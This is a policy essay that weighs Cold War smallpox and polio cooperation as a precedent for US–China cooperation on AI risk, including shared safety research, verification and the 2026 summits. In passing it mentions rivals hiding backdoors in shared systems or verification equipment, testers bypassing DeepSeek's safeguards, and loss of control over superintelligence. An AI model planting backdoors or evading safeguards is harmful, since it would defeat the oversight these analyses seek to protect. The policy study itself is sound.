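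Newsday gives some of the credit to the Lacy–Zarubin Agreement of 1958, under which the two governments arranged scientific and cultural exchanges. The agreement may have helped with the later trials, but Sabin and Chumakov had already visited each other in 1956, so their personal relationship mattered more at the start. Imperial & Global Forum's *There is no Cold War* (2019) likewise attributes the development of live polio vaccines to personal networks, which the WHO used to coordinate research and confirm results.

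Polio was an easier case than smallpox in that neither government had to persuade dozens of others to take part. Vaccinating Soviet children protected them whether or not any other country did the same, so Chumakov did not have to wait for the countries slowest to vaccinate. The work gave Sabin the large trial he needed and the Soviet Union a vaccine.

### Malaria eradication

The Soviet government contributed money to malaria eradication and offered help, although Manela suggests that the campaign excluded the Soviet Union. This makes malaria less useful as a contrast with smallpox. Eby describes how the Martsinovskii Institute, a Soviet centre for malaria research, became part of the WHO's work. He also finds that experts from communist countries criticised the WHO's policies from both inside and outside the organisation.

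The United States still dominated malaria eradication, which probably made the Soviet Union more eager to have a campaign of its own. But a larger Soviet role would probably not have saved the malaria campaign, because it could not have stopped mosquitoes from becoming resistant to DDT.

### Which conditions look necessary?

The three cases had different combinations of the conditions that historians consider important.

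| Condition | Smallpox eradication | Polio vaccine trials | Malaria eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each superpower expected to gain | Yes | Yes | Clearer for the United States |
| The method worked | Yes | Yes, as the trials confirmed | Only in some countries |
| What they shared had little military value | Yes | American officials disagreed | Yes |
| Each could contribute separately | Yes | No, Chumakov needed Sabin's virus | Yes |
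| A neutral organisation took part | The WHO ran the campaign | The WHO checked results | The WHO ran it, but with a strong American identity |
| Other governments had to act | Yes, dozens | Hardly any | Yes, dozens |

Cooperation seems to require that each side expects to gain. Neither superpower had much reason to help the other out of goodwill, and in both successful cases each got something it wanted for its own people. Cooperation also seems to require that neither side believes it is giving the other an important military advantage. The State Department could overrule the Defense Department about polio virus, but doing so would have been much harder with something more dangerous.

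Separate contributions made the smallpox campaign easier, but they were not essential to cooperation. The polio trials succeeded even though Chumakov depended on an American scientist for the virus. A neutral organisation was probably necessary for smallpox because so many governments had to take part, whereas two scientists could arrange most of the polio work themselves. Détente was not necessary in either case, although both efforts began only after Soviet relations with the West had started to thaw.

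The malaria eradication campaign showed that governments can work together for years on a method that fails. The disappointment can then make the next joint project harder to start.

It is impossible to tell from one success how much each condition mattered. The smallpox campaign had a good vaccine, modest costs, willing experts and a neutral organisation, and nobody can rerun it with one of them missing. Historians also study the campaign because it succeeded. Proposals with equally good prospects may have been rejected in committee and left few records, so the known cases probably make cooperation look easier than it was.

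Luck also played a part. The official history, quoted by Barrett, says that the gap between success and failure was narrow and that unpredictable political events often decided the matter in the campaign's favour. The 1966 budget would have failed with three fewer votes, even though the superpowers' interests would have been the same.

It is also uncertain whether eradication needed both superpowers. Manela thinks the programme could hardly have started without American money and Soviet vaccine. Without the Soviet gifts, India would have had far too little vaccine in the early 1960s. But endemic countries paid most of the cost, Sweden became a major donor, and India learned to make its own vaccine. With only one superpower's help, the campaign might have failed or taken several years longer.

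COVID-19 shows that a common danger and an existing health organisation are not enough to make rivals cooperate. According to a 2021 Newsday article, tensions between the United States and Russia had prevented them from developing and distributing vaccines together. Russia was exporting its own vaccine, and the article accused the United States of hoarding doses. By contrast, smallpox vaccine was cheap and familiar by the 1960s, and both superpowers could make enough to protect their own people before giving any away.

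## Does AI risk share the features that made this cooperation possible?

### Who has compared smallpox with AI?

Hardly anyone has compared smallpox eradication with AI risk in any detail. The clearest example comes from a 2026 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post. Tristan Harris, who campaigns against harmful uses of technology, answered the objection that the United States and China could never work together on AI by saying that the superpowers had "collaborated on smallpox vaccines while they were in the Cold War". He got some of the history wrong, speaking of a smallpox "breakout" although the disease was thousands of years old. He also dated the first arms control talks to after a 1983 television film, more than a decade too late.

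The host, Chris Williamson, pointed out that smallpox caused small outbreaks that warned people of worse to come, whereas AI might keep improving people's lives until something went badly wrong. Harris agreed that this was a weakness in the comparison.

Other writers who recommend the smallpox precedent apply it to problems other than AI. Bristol wrote her case study for a project on cooperation between the United States and China, but the dangers she names are climate change and pandemics. Haynes and Li applied the precedent to COVID-19 vaccines, as did *Ethical Dilemmas in Global Vaccine Cooperation and Countermeasures*, a paper by scholars at a Chinese military medical university. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its warnings about AI, gave an award to Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege in 2020, but its announcement, *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020), does not mention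 AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, came closest when he called biology "a role model for other sciences struggling to help and not harm".

People who write about AI cooperation usually cite nuclear history rather than smallpox eradication. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a joint statement by US and Chinese signatories that credits Cold War coordination with helping to "avert thermonuclear catastrophe". In an article summarised by ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, Daniel Castro recommends US–Soviet work on nuclear safety as a model. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* prefers the example of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre that the two superpowers supported during the Cold War.

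Y. Tony Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because it spreads, while nuclear weapons are held by a few states in known places. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. This is a good argument that AI risk crosses borders as a disease does, but it does not show that anyone has a remedy for AI risk comparable to the smallpox vaccine.

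### A harm that both sides recognise

Attacks by criminals and terrorists are the AI risk most like imported smallpox, because they could begin anywhere and hurt both the United States and China. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), the US national security adviser until 2025, lists new biological weapons and cyberattacks on essential services among the threats. In *The Global AI Threat Has Arrived*, S. Alex Yang and Angela Zhang compare the possible disruption from AI cyberattacks with the COVID-19 lockdowns, which closed Chinese factories for weeks. A similar shutdown would soon leave other countries short of medicines and industrial supplies.

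According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber 2026), the American company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These requests are some evidence of attempted misuse, though they do not prove that any of these people could have made a weapon. They show why a government might worry about models built abroad as well as at home.

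The two countries agree less about the danger that people could lose control of AI. Sullivan mentions this as a possibility further in the future. Sullivan also notes that some experts expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a few years, while others expect slow and ordinary change. Singer (2026) accepts in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the two governments cannot yet agree on the most serious risks.

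James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, sees no shared fear of AI and considers this a major obstacle to cooperation. American and Soviet leaders feared the same thing because they remembered the Second World War and had been through the Cuban missile crisis. Lewis thinks China believes it can manage the risk of AI without pausing development. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who say the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

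The smallpox case suggests that rivals can cooperate without fearing exactly the same thing. Infected travellers were crossing the Soviet Union's southern border, while the United States no longer had cases and was mostly paying to prevent new ones. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring rivals together, which seems plausible for terrorism and cybercrime. But in 1966 a health minister could compare the cost of eradication with what the country already spent on vaccination, whereas no government has a comparable figure for the cost of losing control of AI.

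### A remedy and an end point

Doctors had been using smallpox vaccine for more than 150 years when Zhdanov made his proposal, but nothing comparable exists for superintelligent AI. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist whose remarks appear in Pekingnology, said there was still no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty led by the United States and China, also states that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

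The remedy for smallpox was incomplete too. In 1958 much of the vaccine still spoiled in the heat, and the WHO had yet to learn how much it could achieve by tracing cases and containing outbreaks. Governments were able to commit to eradication before they knew exactly how to achieve it. But they already knew that a good vaccination protected the person who received it, and laboratories could test each batch of vaccine. AI developers can test a model in many situations, but they cannot be confident that it will behave the same way in untested ones.

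The malaria campaign suggests that if the United States and China built a joint programme around a safety method that later failed, they might find it harder to agree on a better one.

The treaty proposal avoids this problem by having countries refrain from building superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. This would work if everyone complied, but it requires a much greater sacrifice from governments than the smallpox campaign did, because they would have to give up something they want instead of donating something they can spare.

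AI risk has no obvious end point either. The smallpox campaign ended when cases reached zero and independent commissions had confirmed it. Companies keep releasing new AI models, and making one safe does not make the next one safe. Lewis adds that nobody understands AI well enough to set limits that will last. By contrast, governments that restrict missile exports can set limits on range and payload that stay meaningful for decades.

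Smaller tasks can have clear end points, such as repairing a particular software flaw on every hospital computer. Governments could also agree on forbidden behaviour. In 2023, scientists from several countries proposed requiring developers to shut down any system that crossed certain "red lines". Such lines would only define when governments should act, and governments would have to keep watching for as long as anyone built AI, which is closer to controlling a disease than to eradicating it. Henderson had trouble raising money even when the end of smallpox was months away, so governments may be reluctant to pay for work that never finishes.

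### Help that gives the rival no military edge

The Soviet Union could give away more than a billion doses of vaccine without making any foreign army noticeably stronger. Cooperation on AI is much harder. Sullivan points out that a model useful for science and economic growth can also help to "deliver terrifying lethal effects". An article in Lawfare describes a race in which the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and the loser might face annihilation. A country that fell behind might even attack before its rival could finish. The article concludes that both countries would probably be better off calling off the race, but the same fears would make each wary of helping the other.

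Safety research can contribute to this problem, because work meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, a side effect called a *capability externality*. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. The method makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but also much more useful.

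Suppose a joint project reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 10 to each country and also gives the country behind in AI a capability gain worth 15. The leading country gains 10 and its rival gains 25. Under Grieco's formula for relative gains, the leader values the project at 10 − 15k, where k measures how much it minds its rival gaining more. It will refuse if k is above about 0.67. The trailing country would accept at any value of k, and its eagerness might make the leader more suspicious.

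The difference between what the United States and the Soviet Union saved from smallpox eradication had little military value, so both countries cared little about it. With AI, one country could gain much more than another, and countries could care a great deal about the difference.

Rivals have sometimes shared sensitive technology despite such worries. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports his finding that more complex safety technology required closer technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. Smallpox vaccine was similarly simple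 to share, since the recipient could use it without knowing anything about the donor's laboratories.

### Which safety research could rivals share?

The most careful study of this problem is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Its 22 authors include Scott Singer and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. They do not discuss smallpox, and their historical examples come mostly from arms control and large scientific projects.

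They identify four risks for a country that does safety research with a rival:

- The work might advance AI everywhere, including dangerous abilities that the country would prefer to have alone or not to see developed at all.
- The rival might gain more from it and catch up.
- The work might expose secrets about other technology. To study how AI could attack a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know the grid's weaknesses.
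- The rival might use its access to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor, a secret way into a shared system.

They then apply these tests to four kinds of research. *Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. *Protocols* are agreed procedures and standards. *Infrastructure* includes shared computers and software. *Evaluations* test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

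| Area | Could it advance AI everywhere? | Could it help a rival catch up? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a rival use it to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable in many cases | Yes, for example during inspections | Yes, through backdoors that fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very little | Avoidable by choosing other topics | Not directly, but states can bend standards in their favour |
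| Infrastructure | Yes, though the effect may be small | Yes, but a rival would find it hard to hide | Yes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Yes, if countries share ways to bring out a model's full abilities | Yes, on subjects such as cyberattacks | Little from shared test questions, more from joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Verification is fairly safe because it can be limited to confirming something a country has already stated. Inspectors might learn whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, but nothing else about the model. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

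This limit can be hard to maintain. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also notice how the owner protects the building. A country that helps design the checking equipment could secretly build in a way to cheat. The paper suggests developing the equipment in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

Protocols are safer still because they mainly record what both sides know. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it. They could also set standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without revealing how any company protects its own. The main danger is political, because states and companies often use standards bodies to promote rules that suit them, although according to the paper the most important bodies still work well.

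Sharing infrastructure for AI safety research may be riskier. Researchers need a great deal of computing power to study the largest models, and a rival could use the same computers to build something dangerous. Sharing software for running tests carries less risk. Britain and Singapore have each developed such software, and an international group of AI safety institutes has used both in a trial.

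Evaluations can also reveal more than a country intends. Researchers found that models solved many problems better when told to "think step by step", and developers later built similar instructions into some products. So a technique for testing how dangerous a model is can also make it more capable, and a good test of a dangerous ability gives a hostile developer a score to aim for. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work together on tests for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers, or on making tests more reliable.

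They say that countries should not avoid the two harder areas altogether, and they do not try to measure how useful each kind of cooperation would be. This omission matters for the comparison with smallpox because verification and protocols can help governments make and keep an agreement, but neither solves the underlying problem. A shared definition of an AI incident is more like the WHO's system for reporting smallpox cases than like the vaccine. Reporting was essential to eradication but would have achieved little alone.

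### Cost, contributions and control

Smallpox eradication was cheap for what it achieved. Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars*, published in December 2026, compares the cost with that of a dozen miles of highway. The two-billion figure is presumably in today's money, since international donors and endemic countries spent about $300 million at the time.

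Joint safety research could be cheap too. Harris cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the world spends 2,000 times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. If that is roughly right, governments could double spending on safety for about 0.05 per cent of what developers spend on making AI powerful. Writing standards and reporting incidents would cost even less.

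Restraint on AI would require a country to give up much more than smallpox eradication did, including economic growth and perhaps military strength. Center for American Progress (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Barrett's distinction between kinds of game helps explain the disagreement. If each government thought that building superintelligence would kill everyone, each would stop no matter what the other did. If each wanted to stop only when the other did, each would need reliable assurance that the other was stopping. And if each expected to win a decisive advantage by continuing while the other stopped, both would continue even though they might prefer that neither did. Bessent's remark is consistent with either of the last two cases.

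Soviet vaccine and American money and staff also complemented each other unusually well. It is less obvious that American and Chinese AI researchers have different things to offer, but they already work together a good deal. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although Americans wrote most of their papers without foreign co-authors. Researchers from both countries would be especially useful for testing models in many languages.

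An AI agreement might need fewer participants than smallpox eradication, which depended on dozens of endemic countries. According to the treaty proposal, a coalition including the United States and China could bring other developers into an agreement or stop them. Lewis also thinks agreement becomes harder with every additional participant. But a dangerous model could spread well beyond the country that made it. Goldsmith, an Australian specialist in AI governance, worries particularly about models whose weights anyone can download, because they could help people make biological weapons. Once thousands of people have copies, two governments cannot recall them by agreement.

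Another important difference is the role of companies. Private firms played only a small role in smallpox eradication, and governments and the WHO decided where the vaccine went. In the United States, as Sullivan notes, several competing companies lead AI development, and any effort to reduce the risk has to involve them. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* gives a reason to doubt that they would simply follow government policy. Two administrations used tariffs and export controls to try to pull American firms out of China, and most firms found ways around these measures.

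Companies can also make cooperation easier. Bucknall and colleagues describe how leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage serious risks. Seventeen Chinese companies signed similar promises organised by a government-backed institute. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies called for the US government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown in automated AI research. The doctors who ran the smallpox programme persuaded their governments to do more, but they did not work for competing companies, as these AI employees do.

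### Can anyone verify an agreement on AI?

Sceptics doubt that governments could enforce an agreement on AI even if they wanted one. Sullivan writes that inspectors can count missiles, but that counting algorithms is very different, and discovering everything an algorithm can do is harder still. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control does not suit AI that could match people across most tasks. Lewis calls for governments to amend existing weapons treaties, since AI is not a weapon and may never need its own treaty. He also warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He says that in earlier talks on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that covered American arms but not Chinese ones.

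One reply is that governments could monitor chips instead of algorithms, because training the most powerful models requires large numbers of specialised chips. Bucknall and colleagues say that ways to do this exist but are at an early stage, and that the equipment would have to resist tampering. The treaty proposal also concedes that some future advances in AI could make reliable monitoring impossible. If developers learned to train dangerous models on far fewer chips, for example, inspectors would have much less to look for.

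Supporters of verification also point out that nuclear inspectors did not start with good methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out ways to measure each other's explosions. This history is a fair answer to people who say that verification is impossible in principle, but it does not show whether methods for AI will be ready in time.

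*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that supports a treaty against superintelligence, cites nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as partial precedents for monitoring and enforcement. The biological weapons treaty is a poor precedent because the Soviet Union violated it.

A different reply, drawn from the smallpox case, is that some kinds of help can be used without verifying the giver's intentions. The WHO tested whether Soviet vaccine met the standard, and nobody had to know what the Soviet military was doing in order to use it. Singer similarly argues that the United States and China can cooperate on AI without trust or consensus. The verification objection is therefore strong against a treaty to limit AI but fairly weak against an exchange of useful things that each side can check for itself.

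### Shared defences as the nearest match to vaccine

Software patches and systems for detecting new pathogens are probably the closest equivalents to smallpox vaccine. A patch repairs a flaw that attackers could use to break into a computer. Like vaccine, it protects whoever receives it. A donor can also benefit from giving it away, because criminals who took over thousands of unprotected computers in one country could use them to attack another. The recipient can often inspect and test a patch before installing it.

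*The global AI threat has arrived* (Zhang, 2026) argues that attackers have a growing advantage because organisations are slow to respond. A patch does no good until somebody installs it, just as smallpox vaccine did no good while it sat in a refrigerator in Geneva. Countries could therefore help by training and paying people to protect hospitals and power companies abroad, as well as by supplying the software.

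Patches are riskier to share than vaccine, though. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then use that flaw against anyone who has not installed the patch. Intelligence agencies may want to keep some flaws secret to exploit them. A government might also suspect a rival of hiding a backdoor in a patch. The two countries could reduce these risks by publishing patches for everyone and concentrating on widely used civilian software. They would still never finish, because programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

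Pathogen detection avoids some of these difficulties. Laboratories that can quickly identify an unfamiliar virus are useful whether it came from nature, an accident or a person using AI, so governments don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is before funding such laboratories. Lewis thinks biological weapons will remain unpredictable and hard to use even if AI makes them easier to design. Even if he is right, better detection would still help with natural epidemics.

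The practice of sending smallpox specimens to Atlanta and Moscow in alternate weeks is a working model for the laboratories. But it depended on countries admitting that they had cases. A government that wanted to hide an outbreak or a weapons accident could withhold samples, as the Soviet Union did after the deaths in Aralsk.

These defences would help most against people who misuse AI. They would help much less against a superintelligent system that nobody could control, which might find weaknesses faster than defenders could repair them. Shared defences would therefore deal with only part of AI risk, unlike the smallpox vaccine, which could end the disease.

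### Secret programmes

80,000 Hours' *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete* and a Taipei Times (2024) editorial about people using AI to engineer pathogens both mention the Soviet biological weapons programme. Neither draws an important lesson from it for joint work on AI safety, which is that American and Chinese researchers could spend years exchanging patches and agreeing on standards without learning what either country's military was building.

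Chinese or American scientists could honestly describe their governments' plans and still be wrong, because they might not know what those plans are. Soviet health officials, likewise, may not have known about Zagorsk.

Joint work that does not depend on inspecting military sites can begin sooner and continue while each side suspects the other. That may be enough for defences against criminals, but it is not enough if the main danger is a secret project to build superintelligence. The treaty proposal says every party would want assurance that the others had no such project, and successful cooperation on patches would not provide it.

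Joint safety work could make a secret programme more valuable, as eradication did for smallpox weapons, though for a different reason. Armies have reason to avoid systems that behave unpredictably, so a reliable way to make AI follow instructions could encourage them to use it more. If a government shared such a method to prevent accidents, its rival could use it to build a more dependable weapon. Bucknall and colleagues similarly warn that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment.

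## What have the United States and China tried on AI, and how does it compare?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. According to American officials, they had also agreed to keep people in charge of major military decisions. Neither government had announced a joint budget, staff or research programme. Most of the progress came between May and November 2026, after earlier contacts had lapsed.

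### Early contacts, 2023–2024

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risks, but accepted no binding obligations.

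President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California two weeks later and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. AI was a minor part of the meeting. Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged that the White House's main successes were a Chinese commitment to curb the trade in fentanyl ingredients and the resumption of military talks. Xi pressed Biden to lift export controls on sensitive equipment, and that dispute has accompanied every later conversation about AI.

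American and Chinese officials held the promised talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

The United States and China found it easier to agree at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had co-sponsored a smallpox resolution in 1964.

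When Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, in Lima in November 2024, both governments announced that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning anything else, and it included no way to check compliance. But both governments published the same commitment, which they have not always done since.

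### A quiet year

The two governments had little official contact on AI safety in 2025, President Trump's first year back in office. China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris that February, and the United States refused to sign. Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in South Korea in the autumn. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, American semiconductor companies and access to China's market. AI mattered to the deal mainly as an industry that needed chips and minerals.

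### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China then announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had made no similar announcement. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful, saying the meeting had moved AI into a more practical framework for talks. Four months later, the two governments had still signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

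The talks began in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. They agreed to keep discussing AI safety and considered a system for reporting AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called them the countries' first AI dialogue, but the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier.

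Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. According to the Chinese summary quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump was publicly resisting new restrictions at the time, but the visit produced a written agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' versions side by side.

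| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless in a short announcement but could matter in an agreement that had to define which systems it covered.

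The same Chinese text, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It lists the AI channel seventh of the eight items.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

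Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, the two had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This went further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes no military agreement. It has Xi calling, in vague terms, for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control.

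The military promise is therefore less well documented than the nuclear one of 2024. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days later that neither side had explained how the promise would work. A commander could spend a few seconds approving a list of targets chosen by AI, and that would still count as human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

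Xinhua's account also leaves open whether the Dialogue held its November session separately from the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Earlier controls had mainly limited chip exports to China, so Chinese companies could still rent time on powerful chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

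The United States wants to stay ahead of China, but it had been willing to let China buy some chips. By the Beijing summit in May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, though not the most advanced. Nvidia had delivered none, because the Chinese government was urging companies to buy domestic chips, Asia Times reported. China wants to stop depending on American suppliers. In November Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that there were still few orders.

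Smallpox had no equivalent dispute, because neither superpower tried to keep the other from making vaccine. Computing power is useful for safety research, commercial products and weapons, so the United States is restricting China's access to a resource that a large joint programme would need.

The rule did not stop the Shenzhen talks. Bessent argued that human control of military action had "nothing to do with competition". The smallpox campaign similarly continued through the Vietnam War, although by then it had its own staff and routines. The AI talks are part of the trade consultations, and the same officials negotiate tariffs. This gives the negotiators access to both leaders, but it also means that a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks. By contrast, health officials ran the smallpox campaign, and political leaders mostly left them alone.

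### Who could play the WHO's part?

The WHO gave the superpowers a place to meet, a small technical staff and a third party to take the credit. No organisation provides all three for AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy and limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other groups. Its first sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

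The United States let the resolution pass but has opposed the UN's role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. Two Americans sit on the panel, but they do not represent their government.

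The United States and the Soviet Union also lost the May 1966 vote on the smallpox budget, but they still had to pay their shares. The panel has no programme of its own that countries must fund in this way, so the United States can largely ignore the panel.

China wants the UN to lead global AI governance. Asked in September whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the UN the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also said China was willing to continue the bilateral talks. In 2025, the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Americans would struggle to see a body proposed by China and based there as neutral.

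The strongest technical staff work in national AI safety institutes, government offices that study and test advanced models. In 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China, launched a network of these institutes. That year, the American and British institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, by agreement with the companies. This shows that government scientists can examine a private company's model without first settling every question about AI.

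| Body | American government | Chinese government | Who pays | Staff and technical authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Voted against its members | Supports it | UN support and voluntary contributions | 40 part-time experts, who assess evidence but do not inspect models |
| UN Global Dialogue | Opposes UN control of AI | Supports it | UN support and voluntary contributions | A meeting, with no power over developers |
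| Network of AI safety institutes | Founding member | Not a founding member | Each government pays for its own institute | Specialists who test models, usually with the developer's consent |
| US–China Dialogue and incident channel | Takes part | Takes part | Not announced | Not announced |

The network comes closest to the laboratories that tested smallpox vaccine for the WHO. But while the WHO kept its complaints about Soviet vaccine private, the network's American member has judged Chinese products in public. In September 2025 the US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The finding may well be right, and users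 needed to know it, but a Chinese official would not regard the institute as neutral, especially since the commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

Singapore, a founding member of the network with close ties to both countries, might be a more acceptable place for joint tests. Hosting them would require both governments' agreement and a lot of computing power.

### Is this 1958, the early 1960s or 1967?

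US–China diplomacy on AI looks most like smallpox diplomacy from 1959 to 1965, when governments agreed that eradication was urgent but kept giving the WHO almost no resources for it. American and Chinese leaders likewise agree that AI should remain under human control, but nobody has said who will respond to an alert.

| | Smallpox, 1958–59 | Smallpox, 1959–65 | Smallpox, from 1967 | AI, December 2026 |
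|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Eradication, proposed and then adopted | Eradication, with no deadline | Eradication in ten years | Human control and fewer incidents, neither defined |
| Method | Mass vaccination | Mass vaccination | Vaccination, and finding and containing outbreaks | None for the most serious risks |
| Central funding | A study | Far less than 1 per cent of the WHO's spending | About $2.4 million a year from the WHO | No joint fund announced |
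| Central staff | None | One medical officer and a secretary for most of the period | A unit of about ten people | None announced |
| Practical help | Soviet offer of 25 million doses | About 100 million Soviet doses a year to India | Vaccine, money and specialists from many countries | A planned exchange of testing methods |

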